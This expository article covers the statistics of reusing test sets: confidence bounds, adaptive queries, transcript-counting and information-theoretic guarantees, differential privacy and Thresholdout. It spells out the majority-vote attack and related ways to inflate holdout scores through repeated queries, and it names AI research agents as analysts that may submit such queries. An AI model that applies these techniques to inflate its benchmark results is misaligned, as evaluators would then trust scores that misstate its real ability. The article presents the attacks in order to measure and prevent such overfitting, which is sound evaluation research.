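# Formal limits of dynamic benchmarks and repeated test-set reuse

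## Why a reused test set loses its guarantee

In machine learning, a test set is a collection of cases with known answers on which researchers score a model after training it. The score estimates how the model would do on new cases. Statistical theory gives this estimate a precise margin of error, provided that whoever chose the model used no information from the test set. This condition often fails in practice. Research groups score many variants on one public benchmark, entrants in prediction competitions resubmit for months, and an automated system can query a score thousands of times. Some test designers respond by restricting what each query reveals. Others use dynamic benchmarking, in which they renew the test in rounds and add cases that current models get wrong. Since about 2014, computer scientists have worked out what each response can and cannot guarantee.

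### The holdout method

The *population* is the full distribution of cases on which performance matters, such as all the messages a spam filter will ever process. Evaluators can't score a model on every case, so they collect a finite *sample*. In the holdout method, they split the sample, train the model on one part and score it on the other, the *holdout*. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), a position paper on evaluation, describes this split as the foundation of traditional benchmarking.

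The *analyst* is whoever submits models to the holdout, whether a person, a research community or an AI agent. Each submission is a *query*. The *mechanism* is the rule for replying to queries, and it usually returns the score, perhaps rounded. The *transcript* is the complete record of replies. The *overfitting gap*, which an evaluator wants to keep small, is a model's score on the reused holdout minus its score on the population.

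According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

### The margin of error for models fixed in advance

Take one model with true accuracy p on the population, and then draw n holdout items independently. Each item works like a coin toss that comes up "correct" with probability p, and the holdout score is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

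P(|score − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 items, ε is about 0.043, so an evaluator who sees a score of 80% can say with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is within about 4.3 points of that score. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

For several models, the evaluator applies the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure among k models is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. The right-hand side becomes 2k·exp(−2ε²n), which is how *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, states the result. With 1,000 items, the margin is about 8.0 points for 10,000 models and 9.4 for a million. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so the margin for 10,000 models is less than twice the margin for one. An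 evaluator who lists the 10,000 models before drawing the holdout can score them all, pick the winner and still trust the winning score to within about 8 points.

### Adaptive queries

Both steps of that argument require the models to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose instead that an analyst looks at the scores of ten models and uses them to design an eleventh. Blum and Hardt write this as f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}), where f_t is the model submitted in round t, R_i is the score released in round i, and A is the analyst's strategy. The scores depend on the holdout, so f_t depends on it too. Chance features of these particular items may have influenced the analyst's choice of f_t, so the model's answers on the n items are no longer independent tosses with probability p, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

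The union bound fails for a related reason. It applies only to a list of models fixed before the test set is drawn. The analyst would have submitted different models if the scores had been different, so the list must include every model the analyst might have submitted. That list is far longer than the k models actually submitted.

A query of this kind is *adaptive*, and a team can make one without any bad intent. According to Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, the problem arises when a team modifies its model because of a holdout score it has seen, even if it only changes the learning rate. Hardt's example from ordinary statistics is Freedman's paradox. An analyst who wants to explain blood pressure with hundreds of dietary variables keeps the ones that correlate with it in the data, fits a regression on them, and runs the standard significance test on the same data. Because the test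 doesn't correct for the selection, it can indicate a strong relationship where none exists.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt measured the possible damage with a construction that anyone can carry out. In the slightly different version used here, the holdout has n items whose yes/no labels come from fair coin tosses, so no model can beat 50% on the population.

1. The analyst submits k models, each of which guesses every label at random.
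2. The analyst inverts each guess that scored below 50%, swapping yes and no.
3. The final model answers each item by majority vote among the k guesses.

A random guess at the labels of n test items scores 50% on average but seldom exactly. Its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and its average distance from 50% is 1/√(2πn), which is about 1.26 points for 1,000 items. Inverting every guess that scores below 50% moves its score the same distance above 50%. Each of the k guesses is then right on a given holdout item with probability about 0.5126.

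Voting adds the small advantages up. With k = 1,000, an item receives on average 512.6 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and the final model gets the item right if the correct votes exceed 500. That threshold lies 0.80 standard deviations below the average, so the probability is about 79%. In general the expected score on the reused holdout is about

Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On a fresh item the final model scores 50%, because only the old items influenced which guesses the analyst inverted. The overfitting gap is 29 points.

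The attacker never sees a test item. A guess can be any function that assigns an arbitrary label to each input, and a vote among such functions is also such a function. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) stress this property of attacks that treat each item separately in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The attacker learns about the labels only through the k scores, and the attack uses only whether each score was above or below 50%.

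Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the weak guesses, whereas the version above inverts them. Discarding them leaves about half the votes and, by the same calculation, gives a score of about 71% for k = n = 1,000. They prove that with probability 2/3 the advantage over guessing is at least of order √(k/n), even if every released score is wrong by as much as 1/√n. Rounding is therefore a poor defence. The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, and by their calculation the attack still works at that precision on any holdout of up to ten billion items. They also simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels. Only 4,000 of these determined the public score, and the attacker did not need to know which. As submissions accumulated, the vote's public score kept improving, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

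The lecture slides *Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith and Ullman, 2025) use another variant, which weights each guess by how far its accuracy is from 50%. In their simulation with 1,000 items and 100 queries, the accuracy estimate is about 0.10 too high, close to what the formula above gives for equal votes. The table applies the formula to three query budgets, also for 1,000 items, and adds a more modest strategy of reporting only the best random guess.

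| Random guesses submitted | 95% margin for that many models fixed in advance | Best single guess, expected score | Majority vote, expected score on the reused holdout | Majority vote on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The best single guess stays inside the margin because none of the guesses depends on the holdout. The vote is the only submission that uses the transcript, and the only one that exceeds the margin. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) likewise observes that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make raw averages unreliable. To cover the vote, the union bound would have to include every vote that could have resulted. A thousand scores, each above or below 50%, lead to 2^1000 possible votes,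 and including them all gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

With raw scores, the worst-case gap grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. Feldman and colleagues call this "an exponential loss in k". Dwork and colleagues express the same fact in terms of test-set size. To keep every answer within a given tolerance, the number of items must grow in proportion to the number of adaptive queries, but only with the logarithm of the number of fixed queries.

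### How close the attack comes to ordinary work

Although nobody enters a competition with random guesses, the attack is relevant in practice. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in their textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that it resembles ensembling, the common technique of combining several models into one. An analyst who averages the models that did well on the holdout is following the same procedure, but starting with models that are better than random guesses.

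The damage may also be smaller in practice. Feldman and colleagues show that the attack weakens as the number of possible labels grows. With m classes, k queries and n test examples, their most efficient version gains an advantage of order √(k/(m²n)), so at equal n an attacker needs roughly 25 times as many queries with ten classes as with two. They then tried to overfit ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Their best attack used an existing good model's predictions to narrow each image down to a few likely labels, and it gained about 3 points in 5,000 queries. The binary formula would give about 10 points for the same numbers. They argue that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident. This is much less reassuring when an analyst searches systematically for whatever raises the score.

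The safest remedy is to test on fresh items, but it also needs the most data. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a study of how contestants can exploit a competition's scoring service, recommends judging them only on items for which the service has never reported an accuracy. Kaggle does something similar when it ranks the final entries on a separate, private part of the test set. This protects the final ranking but leaves the public scores as unreliable as before. Using fresh items for every adaptive query would make the public scores reliable too, but the available data would have to be divided among the queries, which Dwork and colleagues consider prohibitive in many applications.

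### Accurate scores and better models

Two different guarantees are at stake in this literature, and an argument for one is easily taken as an argument for the other.

*Accuracy of scores* means that the reported score is close to the population value. Blum and Hardt's formal definition requires that, whatever strategy the analyst follows, the probability that any of the k released scores is off by more than ε is at most a small δ. Some mechanisms have a weaker goal. The Ladder, for example, releases a new score only when a submission beats the best so far by a set margin, and it has to be accurate only about the best model.

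*Progress of models* means that several rounds of testing models and renewing the test produce models with lower error on the population. This is the hope behind dynamic benchmarks, but collecting harder cases does not guarantee it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds.

Either guarantee can hold without the other. If a mechanism correctly reported 50% for every random guess and for the vote among them, its reports would be perfectly accurate but show no progress. Conversely, according to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, rankings of image models largely carry over from one dataset to another, while the accuracy figures do not. A benchmark can therefore lead researchers to better models even when its numbers are wrong for the cases they care about.

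Neither guarantee shows that the test measures the right thing. Hardt and Recht borrow measurement theory's distinction between a construct, such as the toxicity of a paragraph, and the procedure that turns it into a number, such as a labelling rule for annotators. If the rule measures toxicity poorly, a larger holdout or a more careful mechanism only yields a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The population may also be a poor choice. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* argues that people expect generative models to cope with entirely new inputs, so a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data is not demanding enough.

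Evidence on the two guarantees comes from proofs, constructed attacks, records of practice and controlled experiments. Proofs cover every analyst, including hostile ones, as long as their assumptions hold. They usually assume independent draws from a fixed population, and the worst case they cover may be far from anything people do. A constructed attack, such as the majority vote, shows that a failure is possible and how many queries it takes, but not whether normal work leads to it. Records of practice are needed for that. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions in which many entrants had scored themselves repeatedly on the same holdout. Such records show how much overfitting occurred under the habits and rules of the time, but a more persistent analyst could overfit more. In a controlled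 experiment, researchers choose the analyst, the query budget and the mechanism, and vary one at a time. They can therefore attribute a gap to its cause, but only for the analysts and tasks they tried.

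## Proofs based on how many bits of feedback are released

If a mechanism has only a few possible replies, an evaluator can count every model that an adaptive analyst might submit and apply the union bound again. When the count is small enough, the margin of error for adaptive queries is only modestly larger than for models fixed in advance.

### Counting transcripts

The argument has four steps.

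1. Fix everything that does not depend on the holdout: the training data, the analyst's strategy and all random seeds. Each submission is then a function of the earlier replies, and the final model is a function of the transcript.
2. Suppose the transcript always fits into b bits. There are at most 2^b possible transcripts, and therefore at most 2^b possible final models. Someone without the holdout could produce them all by running the analyst once for each transcript and supplying the replies by hand.
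3. This list exists before anyone draws the holdout, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model on it.
4. By the union bound, the probability that any model on the list has a score more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2^b · 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The analyst's final model is on the list, so its score is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any strategy, including a hostile one. If the replies are single bits, replacing b with b + 1 in the formula extends the guarantee to every model submitted along the way, because there are fewer than 2^(b+1) partial transcripts.

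The argument comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They call it a description-length bound because b bits are enough to describe the outcome to someone who knows the rest of the setup. In their more general version, a bad outcome that has probability at most β for every fixed set of replies has probability at most 2^b·β when the replies come from the data. The bad outcome can be a wrong accuracy estimate, a wrong false-alarm rate or anything else with a known failure probability.

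Under the formula, an evaluator who wants a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence needs about 738 items to score one model fixed in advance, and about 139 more for every bit of feedback released.

### What each kind of answer costs

A reply with r possible values releases up to log₂ r bits. An exact score on 1,000 pass/fail items can take 1,001 values, so it releases up to about 10 bits. The table applies the bound to a holdout of 1,000 items at 95% confidence.

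| Reply to each query | Bits per reply | Replies possible before the margin exceeds 10 points | Margin after 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on every single item | 1,000 | 0 | no guarantee |
| Full score | 10.0 | 2 | 59 points |
| Score rounded to whole percentage points | 6.7 | 3 | 48 points |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 5 | 39 points |
| Pass/fail verdict, or "improved or not" | 1.0 | 23 | 19 points |

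On a yes/no task, an analyst who learns which items a model got right, as in the first row, knows every label after one query. Rounding has a limited effect because the number of bits released depends on the logarithm of the number of possible values. Rounding to whole points makes the scale about ten times coarser but reduces the number of bits by only a third.

Coarser answers can't solve the problem on their own, because even a reply with two possible values counts as a full bit. For 10,000 unrestricted one-bit answers on 5,000 items, the margin is about 83 points, so a reported accuracy of 90% would be compatible with any true accuracy above 7%. For 10,000 models fixed in advance, the margin on the same holdout is 3.6 points.

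The crudeness of the proof only partly explains this. The majority-vote attack needs only one bit per query, and with 10,000 queries and 5,000 coin-toss labels it reaches an overfitting gap of 37 points. With fewer queries, the attack gains about 0.32·√(k/n), while the bound allows about 0.59·√(k/n). A proof that permits arbitrary yes/no questions can therefore improve on simple counting by at most a factor of about two. A tighter bound requires a mechanism that restricts which sequences of answers can occur.

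### Counting improvements

In a long search for a better model, most attempts fail. If the mechanism reports only whether each submission beats the best so far, most of its replies will be "no". Far fewer transcripts are possible with only a handful of "yes" replies than with any number of them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, turn this into a bound for AI research agents. Their mechanism stores the best holdout score so far and returns only "improved" or "not improved". Before the run, the evaluator sets a maximum number of queries, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K, and the run ends when it reaches either limit.

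The proof counts the ways in which the analyst can arrive at the j-th improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, which gives

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

patterns, where C is the binomial coefficient. Each pattern determines one model, as before: run the analyst with those replies and take the model it submitted at the last "improved". If the evaluator divides the failure probability δ equally among the K possible improvements, the half-width of the confidence interval at the j-th improvement is

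ε_j = √(ln(2K·N_j / δ) / (2n)).

Bertran and colleagues give an example with 50 queries, 7 improvements, 5,000 items and 95% confidence. The first improvement has only one possible feedback pattern, and the half-width of its confidence interval is 2.4 points. The half-width grows to 3.1 points for the second improvement, which has 49 possible patterns, to 3.9 for the fourth, which has 18,424, and to 4.7 for the seventh, which has about 14 million. Those 14 million patterns amount to 24 bits, whereas 50 unrestricted one-bit answers would release 50 bits and give a half-width of 6.2 points.

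The saving is much larger in long searches. The next table gives the half-width at the last permitted improvement, again for 5,000 items.

| Queries | At most 7 improvements | At most 20 improvements | At most 100 improvements | Any one-bit answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 points | 6.1 points | – | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 6.4 points | 9.9 points | 18.1 points | 26.4 points |
| 10,000 | 7.4 points | 11.9 points | 23.7 points | 83.3 points |

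With at most 7 improvements, going from 50 queries to 10,000 adds less than 3 points. A "not improved" answer releases almost no information, while an "improved" answer releases up to log₂ T bits, or about 13 bits when T is 10,000.

Dwork and colleagues had already used this kind of counting in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers any yes/no question about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a given value. It stops after m questions or B positive answers. The number of possible transcripts is then at most about m^B, so the number of bits released again depends mainly on the number of positive answers allowed. They leave it to the analyst to stay within that limit by asking questions that seldom get a positive answer.

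An analyst can easily waste a budget of improvements, because one more correct item counts as an improvement. Blum and Hardt's Ladder requires each improvement to exceed a minimum size, though it releases a rounded score instead of a single bit. Whether a few improvements are enough for useful research is an empirical question. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested did about as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores.

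They also tighten the interval for accurate models. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a fair coin, but the results of a model that is right 94% of the time vary much less. An inequality that accounts for this shrinks the margin by a factor of roughly √(4p(1 − p)) for an accuracy of p. At 94% accuracy on an image-recognition test with 5,000 items, the interval at the last improvement narrows from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below it and 2.0 above.

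The same counting argument can apply to a message sent after the search instead of to the feedback during it. Suppose an agent searches with full scores and then passes a short message to a fresh agent, which has the training data but no access to the holdout. The second agent's model depends on the holdout only through the message. A message of at most B tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of V tokens can take at most V^(B+1) forms. With 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 550 bits, or a margin of 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues consider this figure loose, because the bound counts every possible string, while real messages use a small stock of technical shorthand. The guarantee covers the second agent's model but not the first agent's score.

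### Answers that are informative only on average

Counting bits treats predictable and surprising replies alike. If a submission is far worse than the current best, the mechanism will reply "not improved" for almost any sample of items, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the actual sample. Information theory accounts for this through *entropy*, the average surprise of a reply in bits. A yes/no answer has one bit of entropy if both replies are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if it is "no" 99% of the time. The *mutual information* between the transcript and the holdout is the average number of bits that the transcript reveals about the holdout. It is at most the transcript's entropy, which is at most the b bits needed to write the transcript down.

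Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved that mutual information limits the average error of a result chosen after looking at the data. For pass/fail items, and with the mutual information I in bits, their bound becomes

|expected overfitting gap| ≤ √(I ln 2 / (2n)).

This is the description-length formula with I in place of b and without the term for the confidence level. If each answer in the earlier example of 10,000 one-bit answers on 5,000 items is "no" with probability at least 99%, whatever the previous answers were, the transcript carries at most about 810 bits. The bound on the expected gap then falls from 83 points to 24, or to 9 if the probability is at least 99.9%. Adding up the information in this way is valid for adaptive queries, and *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky,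 2017) also shows this for sequences of learning algorithms.

In one of Russo and Zou's simulations, an analyst looks at 1,000 noisy estimates and reports the largest. If all the true values are zero, each estimate is equally likely to be chosen, so the entropy of the choice is at its maximum of about 10 bits, and the reported value is badly inflated. If one true value is much larger than the rest, the same estimate is chosen in almost every sample, and both the entropy and the inflation shrink. Similarly, choosing the top-scoring model inflates its score less when it is far ahead of its rivals than when several models are nearly equal.

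Russo and Zou also show that only information related to the reported number matters. In their example, a researcher measures many biological markers, picks the one with the largest sample variance and reports its mean. The choice depends heavily on the data, but the sample mean and sample variance of independent, normally distributed measurements are independent, so the reported mean is unbiased. A bound based on counting possible transcripts would still include all the information in the choice of marker.

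A mechanism can limit the information it releases by subsampling. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) analyses mechanisms that answer each query from a small random subset of w of the n items and allow only a few possible answers. Up to logarithmic factors, adaptivity adds no more error than sampling already causes as long as the number of queries times the number of possible answers is below n/w. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens gradually and disappears at about n²/w². With 5,000 items, one item per query and yes/no answers, those limits are 2,500 queries and 12.5 million. By comparison, counting bits gives a margin of 42 points at 2,500 queries. The drawback of subsampling is that each answer tells the analyst very little.

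The main weakness of mutual information is that it is an average, so it can be small even if a mechanism occasionally reveals every label. A mechanism that releases nothing 99% of the time and all 1,000 labels the other 1% reveals 10 bits on average, as many as one full score. The expected gap is small, but in one run out of a hundred the analyst can reach a perfect score without learning anything about the population. A guarantee for individual runs therefore requires far more test items. To keep the error below α with probability 1 − β, Xu and Raginsky need a number of items that grows with I/β, so a 5% failure probability multiplies the information term by 20. For 10 bits and a margin of 5 points, their theorem requires about 114,000 items, while the description-length bound requires about 2,100 for a transcript that never exceeds 10 bits. Dwork and colleagues point out that the problem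 is real, because when only mutual information is bounded, a bad event that would otherwise be extremely rare can become fairly likely.

Their own measure, *max-information*, uses the worst case instead of the average. A transcript has max-information of at most k bits if no transcript makes any holdout more than 2^k times as probable as it was before. Every bad event then becomes at most 2^k times as probable, so the evaluator can multiply the failure probability from Hoeffding's inequality by this factor, just as in the count of transcripts. An approximate version ignores events of total probability β and adds β to the final failure probability. For the mechanism that occasionally releases everything, the exact max-information is 1,000 bits, but with β = 1% the approximate version is zero. The evaluator therefore has to state how much risk of disaster the guarantee leaves out.

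For a transcript of b bits, the approximate max-information is at most b + log₂(1/β), only a few bits more than plain counting gives. Dwork and colleagues can use it to combine very different mechanisms, because it adds up over adaptive steps. It is also low for strongly randomized mechanisms whose output distribution barely changes when one data point is replaced, even if their answers are long. An evaluator can therefore use short answers in one step and noisy answers in the next, and track both with a single total. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) converts bounds on mutual information into bounds on max-information, and uses them to improve Russo and Zou's correction for significance tests chosen after looking at the data. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, measure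 how well someone could recognise the input data from the output, and derive several older kinds of guarantee from that measure.

Counting possible transcripts is still more practical for an evaluator who has to certify a score, because the number follows from the mechanism's rules. Mutual information depends on the unknown population and on what the analyst would have done with other samples, so it is more useful for explaining why ordinary work overfits so little than for guaranteeing a score.

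### Other channels and limits chosen too late

All the transcript bounds rely on the first step of the proof, which assumes that the final model depends on the holdout only through the recorded replies. Any other channel invalidates the count, such as an error message that quotes a test item or copies of test items in the training data. If several teams use the same holdout and read each other's results, their replies belong to one shared transcript. A small leak of known size adds its bits to b, but the size is seldom known.

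An AI agent's language model may have seen a public test set during its original training. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation items out of the agents' workspace and, for tasks such as ImageNet, forbade models pretrained on data that might overlap with the test. The agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, which Bertran and colleagues take as evidence against memorization. They concede that this evidence is not conclusive, and suggest using datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

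The evaluator must also fix the limits before the run. Suppose an agent makes seven improvements, and the evaluator then computes the margin as if seven had been the limit. The union bound then leaves out every transcript with an eighth improvement, even though the run could have produced one. An evaluator who can't predict the number of improvements can instead reserve part of the failure probability in advance for every possible number, with smaller shares for larger numbers. In the example with 50 queries, shares proportional to 1/j² for j improvements widen the interval at the seventh improvement from 4.7 points to 5.0.

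## Proofs based on adding noise to the scores

Counting bits cannot show the benefit of adding random noise to scores, because a noisy score takes at least as many bits to write down as an exact one. Noise helps by hiding how much any single item contributed to the score. Dwork and colleagues based the first general guarantees for adaptive queries on this idea, using a definition from research on database privacy.

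### Differential privacy

Take a holdout S and a second holdout S′ that differs from it in one item. A randomized mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible transcripts,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε measures privacy, not a margin of error as before. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, replacing one item multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.05. A positive δ allows for rare exceptions. Exact scores fail the definition for any useful ε, because replacing one item can change the reply from always 80.0% to always 80.1%.

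Two properties make the definition useful for adaptive queries. Anything an analyst computes from private replies is also private, including the next model. Private mechanisms also *compose*, meaning that an analyst can use several in turn on the same holdout and the whole interaction stays private, though with a larger ε.

The simplest private mechanism for scores is the *Gaussian mechanism*, which adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each score. Changing one item changes a score on n items by at most 1/n. If σ is much larger than 1/n, the noisy replies from S and S′ have nearly the same distribution.

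### The transfer theorem

The *transfer theorem* links differential privacy to overfitting. If a mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the holdout scores, its answers are also close to the population values. Both conditions are necessary, since a mechanism that returns the exact holdout scores isn't private, and one that always returns "50%" is perfectly private but useless.

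Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, give a version with explicit constants. Suppose that all answers lie within α of the holdout scores with probability at least 1 − β. Then, for any positive c and d, all answers lie within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population values with probability at least 1 − β/c − δ/d. Their proof rests on a thought experiment.

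1. The analyst finishes, and the transcript is final. Now imagine redrawing the holdout from its posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible holdout in the light of this transcript.
2. The redrawn holdout and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original pair, so the answers must be close to the redrawn scores too. But the mechanism gave its answers before the redraw. They can be reliably close only if they are close to the average score over the posterior.
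3. Because of privacy, the transcript changes the chance that the holdout contains any particular kind of item by a factor of at most about e^ε. The posterior average of any model's score is therefore within about e^ε − 1 of its population accuracy.

Adding the two distances gives the theorem, with c and d as slack for unlikely transcripts.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier proof, which uses a hypothetical monitor who knows the true population, watches many independent runs and picks out the worst answer across them. The monitor only processes private replies, so this choice is private too, and even the worst answer can't be far off. The proof relaxed the condition on δ from about (β/k)^(1/α) in the original theorem to about αβ. For 10,000 queries, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, this changes the condition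 from 10^−53 to 0.005.

### Why the sample grows with √k

An answer from the Gaussian mechanism has two sources of error. The noise contributes about σ, and overfitting contributes about ε by the transfer theorem. For a single query, ε is roughly 1/(nσ), which is the most one item can change the score (1/n) divided by the size of the noise (σ).

Over k queries, one might expect the total to be k/(nσ). But the evidence that each reply gives about a particular item is random and points in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one. It accumulates like the steps of a random walk, so the total is only about √k/(nσ). The overall error is then about

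σ + √k/(nσ),

which is smallest at σ = k^(1/4)/√n, where it equals 2k^(1/4)/√n. Setting this equal to a tolerance τ and solving for n gives 4√k/τ², so the holdout must grow in proportion to √k.

The √k rate lies between log k for queries fixed in advance and k for exact adaptive answers. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) points out that exact answers are no better in the worst case than fresh items for every query. Apart from logarithmic factors, no mechanism with a practical running time can improve on √k in the worst case.

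The next table gives the values of these rates for 10,000 queries and a tolerance of 10 points. The middle column contains only the rate, without the constant factors, the confidence level or, in the adaptive rows, the factors logarithmic in k. The last column includes all of these and requires every answer to be within 10 points with 95% confidence. The noise figure comes from minimizing Jung and colleagues' bound for the Gaussian mechanism, and the rounding figure comes from counting transcripts.

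| Mechanism for 10,000 queries | Rate alone | Items needed with all constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, models fixed in advance | ln k/τ² = 920 | 645 |
| Gaussian noise, adaptive queries | √k/τ² = 10,000 | 920,000 |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 2.5 points, adaptive queries | k/τ² = 1,000,000 | 2.4 million |
| Fresh items for every adaptive query | k/τ² = 1,000,000 | 6.4 million |

With the constants included, adding noise needs about a seventh as many items as fresh testing, rather than the hundredth expected from the rates alone. The optimal noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.85 points, but the guarantee has to cover the largest of 10,000 draws, and allowing for that draw uses up about half of the 10-point tolerance.

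### Thresholdout

The Gaussian mechanism guards against overfitting on every query. In Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, the analyst has unrestricted access to a training set and uses the holdout only to check results found there, so a query counts against a budget B only when the check fails. The evaluator sets this budget, a threshold T and a noise level σ. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.

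1. The mechanism draws noise γ with scale 2σ and sets a noisy threshold, T + γ.
2. When a query arrives, the mechanism checks the budget. If B is below 1, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise it computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout, and draws fresh noise η with scale 4σ.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than T + γ + η, it returns the training score. The analyst could have computed this number alone and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
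5. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus noise ξ with scale σ. It also reduces B by one and draws a new γ.

This design uses the *sparse-vector technique*, a differential privacy method for answering many threshold questions when few of them get a positive answer. Replacing one holdout item changes every holdout score by at most 1/n, so every query that passed before would still pass if the threshold were 1/n higher. Shifting the threshold's Laplace noise, which has scale 2σ, by 1/n changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). This one factor covers the whole run of passed checks, however long it is. Only a failed check adds to the privacy loss. With the noise terms η and ξ included, the total is ε = 2/(σn) for each unit of budget.

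Suppose an analyst asks m queries, and fewer than B of them overfit the training set by more than half the tolerance τ. All answers are then accurate with high probability if the holdout has on the order of √B·ln(m)/τ² items, up to further logarithmic factors, so the required size grows only logarithmically with m. In SparseValidate, the corresponding algorithm based on counting transcripts, the number of bits needed to describe the transcript grows with B rather than √B.

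A model that has memorized its training data can use up the budget quickly. It may score 100% on that data and 90% on the holdout, so it fails the check on every query if the threshold is well below 10 points. The theorem allows any additional dataset in place of the training set, so an evaluator can avoid this by comparing holdout scores with scores on a second sample that the models were not trained on.

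Dwork and colleagues illustrated the mechanism on synthetic data. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 variables each, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and assigned the labels at random, so that no classifier could beat 50% accuracy. They split the items equally into a training set and a holdout. Their analyst picked the k variables most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout and exceeded a threshold in both sets. The classifier then added up the remaining variables, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. Like the majority vote among random guesses, it combined many small chance correlations with the labels.

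With an ordinary holdout and k = 500, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, averaged over 100 runs. This agreement would have reassured an analyst who didn't know that the labels were random. With Thresholdout at a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

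These results show that the idea can work, but they don't test the theorem. Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise rather than the Laplace noise their proof assumes, and the analyst followed a single fixed strategy that was not designed to defeat Thresholdout.

### The objection about constants

Jung and colleagues concede that this literature has had little impact on practice and name the constants as a major reason. In Bassily and colleagues' theorem, as quoted by Fish, Reyzin and Rubinstein (2017) in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a tolerance of α requires the mechanism to have a privacy parameter of α/64 and stay within α/8 of the holdout scores. With these constants, the 10,000 queries in the table require about 55 million items, over eight times as many as testing each model on fresh items.

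Jung and colleagues' proof reduces this to 920,000, still far more than most test sets contain. On a holdout of 50,000 items, the size of ImageNet's, their bound covers only about 40 adaptive queries at a tolerance of 10 points. Dividing the same items among the queries covers about 120 queries, and rounding scores to the nearest 2.5 points covers about 200. Adding noise starts to cover more queries than dividing the items at roughly 145,000 items and 300 queries, and more than rounding at roughly 310,000 items and 1,300 queries.

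A sharper proof may not lower the error limit for the Gaussian mechanism by much. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, attacked the mechanism on 5,000 items by asking many fixed queries and then combining the answers into one damaging query. Even with 50,000 queries, the resulting root-mean-square error was within a factor of 2.5 of their proven limit. For Thresholdout, the gap between attack and proof was large and grew with the number of queries, so either Thresholdout is much safer than anyone has proved or nobody has found the right attack.

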